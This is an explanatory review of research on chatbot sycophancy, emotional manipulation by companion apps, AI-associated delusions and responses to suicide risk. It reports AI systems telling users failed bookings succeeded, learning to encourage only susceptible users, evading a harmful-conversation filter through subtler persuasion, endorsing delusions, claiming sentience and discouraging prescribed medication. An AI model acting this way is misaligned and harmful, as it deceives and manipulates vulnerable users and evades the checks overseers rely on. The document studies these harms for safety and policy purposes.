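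Real ratings are messier than this, and people may mark down flattery that is too obvious. But there is evidence for the basic mechanism. Anthropic concluded in a 2024 paper that sycophancy is a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments", as Fortune (2026) reports. It was still unclear then how much of it comes from preference training and how much from the text that models first learn from.

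### Training that singles out susceptible users

People differ in how much they reward flattery when they rate a chatbot's responses. If a model can detect from the conversation who rewards it, the model can get higher ratings by flattering only those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can learn to do this, at least with simulated users.

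Researchers repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The susceptible users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them when the researchers left those hints out.

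In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Targeting of susceptible users is hard to detect with ordinary tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests use the same general questions for every model and include nothing that resembles the users the model has learned to treat differently.

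The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would praise a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. It does show that a chatbot can learn to encourage one even if only a small minority of users reward it. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

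### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that many users mourned when it was later withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

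The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

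The notation above shows how adding one signal could tip the balance. Suppose the main reward gives pleasantness a weight of 0.3 and the thumbs data give it 0.8. If the thumbs data make up a share s of the total reward, the combined weight is

w = 0.3 + 0.5s

The flattering answer about the angry email scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds 0.4, which happens when s exceeds 0.2. With these invented numbers, basing just over a fifth of the reward on user feedback is enough to turn an honest model into a flattering one.

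OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

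The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. People will probably give good ratings to a model that has been trained to please them. The testers' vague unease was better evidence of the problem than the trial's results.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

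All of this is the company's own explanation, which called its view of the causes an early assessment. The account gives no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became and does not discuss whether some users were affected more than others. The episode therefore supports the general argument about user feedback but does not show that the targeting Williams and colleagues found happened in ChatGPT.

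### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. Tests of factual agreement miss this kind of flattery, which can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply disagrees with the user but also flatters them.

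The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. On average, the models sided with the Reddit writers in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47%.

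The headline result that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did appears to be an average of differences in percentage points rather than a percentage increase, since nobody can calculate a percentage increase over the Reddit forum's rate of zero. For ordinary advice, the models were 48 points above a human rate of 39%, which would put them at about 87%. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a 47% endorsement rate means it endorsed roughly one statement in ten.

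Another weakness of the Reddit test is that all the writers were in the wrong, so a model that rarely blames anyone would look sycophantic. Researchers could check this by giving the model the other person's account of the same quarrel. If the model then sides with that person, it is flattering whoever is talking to it.

These scores also come from an older generation of models, so they do not indicate how current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would score.

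Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

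| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling right with flattery | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

After a disapproving reply, about 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% after a flattering one. The drop in willingness to repair was smallest, at about 10%, in the live chat, which was the most realistic experiment.

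People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. Anyone who uses a chatbot to get an outside view of a quarrel may therefore mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for independent confirmation.

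The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much came from criticism making them more willing to apologise. Some participants in the live chat may also have been right about their conflict, in which case feeling more right was not a mistake. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and someone who felt less willing to apologise then may still have done so later. But if a chatbot gives the same encouragement after every quarrel, it could do lasting damage to a relationship, which would count as emotional harm.

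### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion chatbots use emotional pressure when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the dataset, and more often in longer ones. The users most involved with a chatbot are therefore the most likely to tell it they are leaving.

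The researchers then audited six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app and classified the companions' replies by hand. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so the average for all six apps is 31%.

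The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming that the companion would suffer, hinting that the user would miss something, and role-playing physical restraint. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

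| Jessie's reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
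| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five tactics made people stay longer. According to the paper's summary, they increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure is so high because people sent almost no messages after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic kept them for about 80 more seconds. It may have worked partly because people naturally wait when somebody says they have one more thing to say.

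The statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint about missing something, and out of anger after the other tactics, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Some of the angry users wrote back to complain. Among users who continued the conversation, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. Guilt had no detectable effect, but these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. It might matter more to someone who has grown attached to a companion over months.

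The companies also have little commercial reason to avoid the most effective tactic, the hint about missing something. In a further experiment with 1,137 people, the needy and restraining replies made participants more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish supports the idea that a company's aims shape how its app behaves. That is plausible, because the other apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras. However, Flourish differs from them in many ways, and the audit can't show that anyone designed the clingy replies. On Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may give clingy replies without any instruction from the company.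 The effect on the user is the same whether or not the company intended it. Eighty seconds is trivial if it happens once, but these experiments don't show what happens to a dependent user who gets such a reply every night.

### Experiments on deliberate manipulation

The largest of these studies tested what happens when somebody instructs a model to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, they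 gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. Telling it to manipulate often made no difference to how many people changed their minds. With or without these instructions, the model was usually more persuasive than the cards on policy and finance. Results were weaker for health, where the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference.

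Some techniques may backfire. People whose conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move towards the model's position, while attacks on an opposing group were associated with more movement towards it. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so they are weak evidence about any single technique. But they are consistent with the farewell experiments, in which appeals to curiosity kept people talking longer than expressions of neediness did.

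The study has clear limits as evidence about emotional harm. Talking to Gemini differed from reading cards in many ways besides manipulation, so a larger effect may come from ordinary persuasion or a livelier format. The funds and supplements were fictional, and the experiments did not cover companionship, romance or mental health. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so the results of a safety test in one country may not hold in another. The main lesson for companies is that counting manipulative phrases in a model's replies does not measure its influence.

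### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to change what training rewards, by giving less weight to users' immediate reactions or adding a signal that penalises flattery. This is likely to make the chatbot somewhat less popular, at least at first. If people are 13% more willing to return to a flattering chatbot, a developer that makes its model franker may lose users to competitors. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that the market will solve the problem and want regulators to require behavioural audits before a model is released.

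In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced harmful behaviour towards susceptible users, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. But the models did better on standard safety tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

The same researchers tried having a second model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task the filter caught only the obvious lies, so training still rewarded subtler deception. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

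Warnings and changes of style look even less promising. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice had about the same effect on people's judgement whether they believed it came from an AI or a person, though they trusted the AI less. A machine-like tone did not protect them either. A rule against emotionally pressuring users who say goodbye would be much simpler to apply, because developers can test a chatbot's replies directly, as was done in the audit of companion apps. The rule would mainly hurt the company, because people would spend less time using its chatbot.

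A more serious objection is that a less agreeable chatbot may also be colder, so distressed people would get less comfort from it or stop using it. Some of the evidence supports this. For example, warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood in the short term in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Relief during use may not last, however. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults talk with role-playing companions for a week and then stop for a week. People who were already depressed, lonely or socially anxious felt some relief while they used the companions, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms were worse afterwards. The study doesn't settle the objection, because it did not compare the companions with a franker chatbot or with none, and the decline could have come from losing the companion. It also excluded people with serious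 mental health conditions, who are most at risk if a chatbot becomes too cold or too flattering.

The objection is weaker if developers can reduce flattery without reducing warmth. Cheng and colleagues wrote warm replies that disapproved of what the user had done and machine-like replies that approved of it, and the approval rather than the warmth changed people's judgement. The experience of Kirk and colleagues suggests that separating warmth from approval may be harder in training than in a written script. Still, a chatbot can tell a woman who has shouted at her sister that the evening sounds exhausting, and then ask how her sister would describe it. The flattering replies in the experiments were less likely to mention the other person.

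## How long conversations can reinforce delusions

A chatbot that tells people they were right in a quarrel may also affirm a delusion, a belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, gives two reasons for this hypothesis: the conversations feel real, and few people understand the technology, which could lead to paranoia.

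### The proposed loop

Suppose a man, half joking, tells a chatbot late one evening that the amounts on his bank statements might be a code. The chatbot calls the pattern intriguing and offers to look for more. The model processes that reply before writing its next one, so it is now continuing a conversation in which the code is a shared project. The man checks older statements, finds more matches, as anyone would with enough numbers, and comes back more convinced. By 3 a.m. he is exhausted, and his wife, who would have laughed at the idea, is asleep. If the chatbot has a memory feature, a note about the code may reappear in the next day's conversation.

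The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that many reported cases begin with practical tasks and move on to personal questions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the model's flattery and its tendency to state false things fluently. Others compare the process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them.

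### Chat logs from people who say they were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had told their stories to journalists. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviours and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message. In a check on 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with them (a kappa of 0.57) was close to the agreement among the raters themselves (0.61).

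Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The study left out logs that showed no delusions, so it can't show how often heavy use leads to them. It also classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but that category includes restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages.

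Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to flirt. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this is probably the discouragement figure.

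### Which links in the loop have evidence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to test the loop itself. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then modelled how earlier endorsements changed the odds of later ones. Each earlier endorsement adds an amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that fades with every turn:

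contribution = β × e^(−λt)

Here β is the initial strength, t is the number of turns since the endorsement, and λ is the rate at which the influence fades. The half-life is the number of turns it takes the influence to fall by half.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
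| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot influenced its own later messages most. This effect averaged 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds that the chatbot will endorse a delusion again. Influence that fades slowly also builds up over repeated messages. If the chatbot endorses the delusion on every turn, its combined influence levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−λ)) times the effect of one message, where λ is the rate at which the influence fades. The result is about four times for the chatbot's influence on itself, but only 1.7 times for its influence on the user.

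The most disputed link is from chatbot to user, because a chatbot might only echo a delusion that would have grown anyway. A statistical model without this link fitted the data much worse. Mehta and colleagues present this as dependence over time rather than proof of cause, since something outside the chat could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's. For example, a user who hasn't slept may write stranger messages for hours and get stranger replies.

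The labelling model also read each message together with the three before it, so one delusional message could affect the labels of the next few, which could be mistaken for influence. About a third of the user messages it flagged as delusional were not delusional, according to most human raters.

### Distorted beliefs in ordinary Claude conversations

Researchers received those 19 logs because something had gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, concerns "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5,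 a larger model, then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In these, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users kept believing it, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

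Claude more often validated a false belief that the user had brought, and rarely invented one itself. The user then built on the validation, and the distortion escalated in most of the groups of conversations that the researchers examined. This pattern fits the loop and comes from a far larger sample than the 19 logs. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average, so training on those ratings could reinforce the problem.

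The 0.076% is not a rate of psychosis, since the most common subject of distortion was what another person thinks or feels, as when Claude declared someone's partner a narcissist. It is also a share of conversations, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its accuracy is uncertain too. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". If Claude wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

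### Cases in the clinic

None of these analyses measured how much users slept or who they spent time with. The idea that sleep loss and isolation make it harder for other people to correct a user's false beliefs therefore depends mainly on case reports.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder who had never been psychotic. Short of sleep after a long period on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that it could never replace him. But over another sleepless night it also told her about "digital resurrection tools" and reassured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions disappeared after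 treatment with antipsychotics.

The woman's delusions came back three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and it largely did not encourage the delusions. The two episodes suggest that a chatbot can help to build a delusion, but that delusions can also form without much help from one. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, says in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

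*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him "you might be a prototype for what's next" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed.

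He refused the medication, citing the chatbot, and doctors detained him under mental health law. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He recovered, but he also slept, stopped taking drugs and took medication for a time, so it is unknown whether the ban helped. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his psychosis. But a chatbot that talks a patient out of treatment can do harm whatever caused the illness.

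The order of events differs in two other cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot after his treatment had started, so the chatbot can't have caused the onset, though it might have slowed his recovery. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over the three months before she became psychotic. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which could point to a physical illness.

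Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found such words in the notes of 126 patients, and chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. All 38 were already in contact with psychiatric services, but it is unclear which diagnoses they already had because the researchers could not describe individual cases for privacy reasons.

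Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms. Østergaard, who led the research group, says the 38 cases are only a small part of the total. He may be right, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, but this also means the figure can't be used to calculate a rate.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

Doctors gave these patients existing diagnoses: "unspecified psychosis" for Ms A, a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features for the man who took mushrooms, and first-episode psychosis for the 19-year-old. A separate diagnosis would need agreed criteria and some evidence that these episodes differ from other psychoses in their course or in the treatment they need, and neither exists yet. Many of the reported cases involve only delusions, while psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

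The name also implies that AI causes the psychosis. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Joseph Pierre, who treated Ms A, prefers "AI-associated psychosis". This term means only that AI use and psychosis occurred together.

### Tests with simulated users and replayed conversations

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so they test chatbots with simulated users. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes two such tests. Psychosis-bench uses 12-turn scenarios, and an AI judge scores every reply as grounding the user (0), perpetuating the delusion (1) or amplifying it (2). SIM-VAIL pairs five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, in conversations of up to ten turns.

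*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from real users instead of a simulated one. It drew 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model received the conversation up to a given user message, and another model judged its reply. The table shows how often replies contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

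| Source of replies | Share with delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations. The fair baseline is GPT-4o's 50.3% rather than the original 86.2%, because the researchers picked these stretches for the chatbot's bad behavior, and even the same model was likely to do better on a second try.

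Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic or friendly attachment to the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason before replying made little difference. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. The most recent models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their makers' latest.

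Longer conversation histories made some chatbot behaviour worse. The share of delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages that the researchers added, even after they allowed for how often the chatbot had already given such replies.

*DelusionEval* tests whether a model can change course after another chatbot has reinforced a user's delusion. This is worth testing because a chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest part of the loop in the logs. But the tested models' replies never became part of the conversation, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would have led a user into a delusion by itself.

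### How risk builds up along a trajectory

Morrin argues in *JMIR Mental Health* that most safety tests measure the wrong thing, because they grade a single reply or the end of a short script. Harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The damage may also appear as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people rather than in any one reply. The article is a viewpoint, not an experiment, but the effect of longer histories in *DelusionEval* gives it some support.

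To monitor how a conversation develops, researchers would first have to score every turn. They would record when the chatbot first confirms a belief, whether it later challenges that belief, and how the user's certainty changes. They would also have to check the results of short tests against much longer conversations.

Two people can write the same sentence in very different states of mind, so Morrin wants researchers to collect more than text. After a conversation, they would ask people how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then track their sleep. Clinicians would report suspected cases, and patients who agreed would donate their transcripts for comparison with hospital admissions and changes in medication.

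A company that tracked someone's beliefs for weeks would be keeping something close to a psychiatric record. Mehta and colleagues' model needs only a yes or no label for each message, which could reduce how much of the text researchers handle. But Mehta and colleagues warn that their labels are too inaccurate for screening or triage, and that religious or fictional writing is especially easy to misclassify.

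It is also unclear what a chatbot should do once it detects a problem. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. The evidence that withdrawing like this does harm comes from therapy and crisis lines, so it may not apply to chatbots.

### Does the chatbot cause the psychosis?

A chatbot might cause a psychosis that would not have happened otherwise. It might bring on psychosis sooner, or make it worse, in someone already prone to it. Or it might only supply the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

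The third possibility is that chatbots only supply the subject of a delusion, as other technologies have long done. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, and the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that the content of delusions follows the surrounding culture. But a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer a patient's questions and advise against medication, and the transcripts make it hard to believe that chatbots only ever supply the subject.

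The evidence best fits the second possibility. Evidence that chatbots start psychosis in people who were not prone to it is much weaker, since Ms A had several other risk factors. Early psychosis can also keep people awake and isolate them, which may lead them to use a chatbot more, so heavy use before a diagnosis could be an early symptom.

A randomised trial could separate the three explanations without trying to make anyone ill. Half of the participants would use the ordinary chatbot, and half a version that questions unusual beliefs and encourages people to sleep and talk to someone they trust. Researchers would then count first episodes of psychosis for several years:

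- If chatbots only supply the subject of delusions, both groups would have the same number of cases.
- If they bring psychosis on sooner, the ordinary group would have more cases at first, but the other group would catch up.
- If they start psychosis that would not otherwise have happened, the gap would remain.

To see whether chatbots make episodes worse, the researchers would also have to compare how severe they were and how long they lasted.

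Such a trial would have to be very large. If 3 in 10,000 people had a first episode within a year with the cautious version and 4 in 10,000 with the ordinary one, the trial would need about 550,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest chatbot companies could recruit that many users, and they would need participants' consent to use their health records to count the cases.

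A smaller study could follow a few hundred people at high risk of psychosis, using regular interviews, sleep trackers and donated chat logs. It could show whether a chatbot tends to affirm a belief before or after the person becomes more convinced of it. But it could not rule out other causes unless it also randomised how the chatbot replied.

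## How chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide

When someone tells ChatGPT or Claude that they want to die, software may detect the risk, the chatbot may change its reply, and the user may see a crisis line. ChatGPT may also alert a parent or friend. Any of these steps can fail, and if the software doesn't detect the risk, the other steps usually don't happen.

### Detecting the risk

Anthropic says that a small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide. The model runs separately from Claude, so it can show the user a banner with sources of help even if Claude's reply doesn't address the danger.

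Suicide risk is hard to recognize when each message looks ordinary by itself. A woman might write on Monday that her family would cope without her, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask for help with her will. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

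In OpenAI's tests, its updates raised the rate of safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat a student writing an essay about suicide as a person in danger.

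OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

### Changing the reply

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give information about suicide methods, acknowledge the person's feelings and point them towards help. ChatGPT can still answer the safe part of a request. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had also begun to move sensitive conversations to safer models. Anthropic relies on training and a system prompt to guide Claude's responses.

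A newer model can handle conversations about self-harm worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from long conversations with simulated users who adapt to the chatbot's replies. In the self-harm conversations, 3.3% of replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, violated OpenAI's policy, compared with 9.9% of replies from its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol.

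Scores per reply can make a conversation look safer than it is. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 20 would be

1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 49% for the older model, and 1 − 0.901²⁰ ≈ 88% for the newer one.

Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also made the simulations deliberately difficult, and calls them closer to a "worst case". The company saw no increase in bad replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. This is compatible with the simulation results, because live measurements cover everyday use, and a model could do much worse in rare, long crises without much effect on the average.

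Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse at handling some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. That protects people who use Anthropic's own app, but other companies that build products on these models have to write their own instructions.

### Offering a crisis line

ChatGPT refers people to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and a directory of helplines in most other places. Claude's banner offers local helplines and a link to a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner doesn't return for about two hours after it appears. If someone dismisses it and becomes desperate an hour later, only Claude's replies can direct them to help.

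Users also have to call the helpline themselves. Anthropic doesn't pass conversations to helplines, which protects privacy but means that someone who has just spent an hour explaining their situation to Claude must explain it again to a stranger, possibly after a wait.

### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Anthropic's tests of three Claude models, all since replaced, suggest that a short test can miss a lot. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

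| Model | One message with clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Real conversation, continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on single messages but 30 points apart in longer conversations. In the last test, Claude had to continue conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. The columns don't isolate the effect of length, because each test used different scenarios and the longer tests measured more kinds of behaviour.

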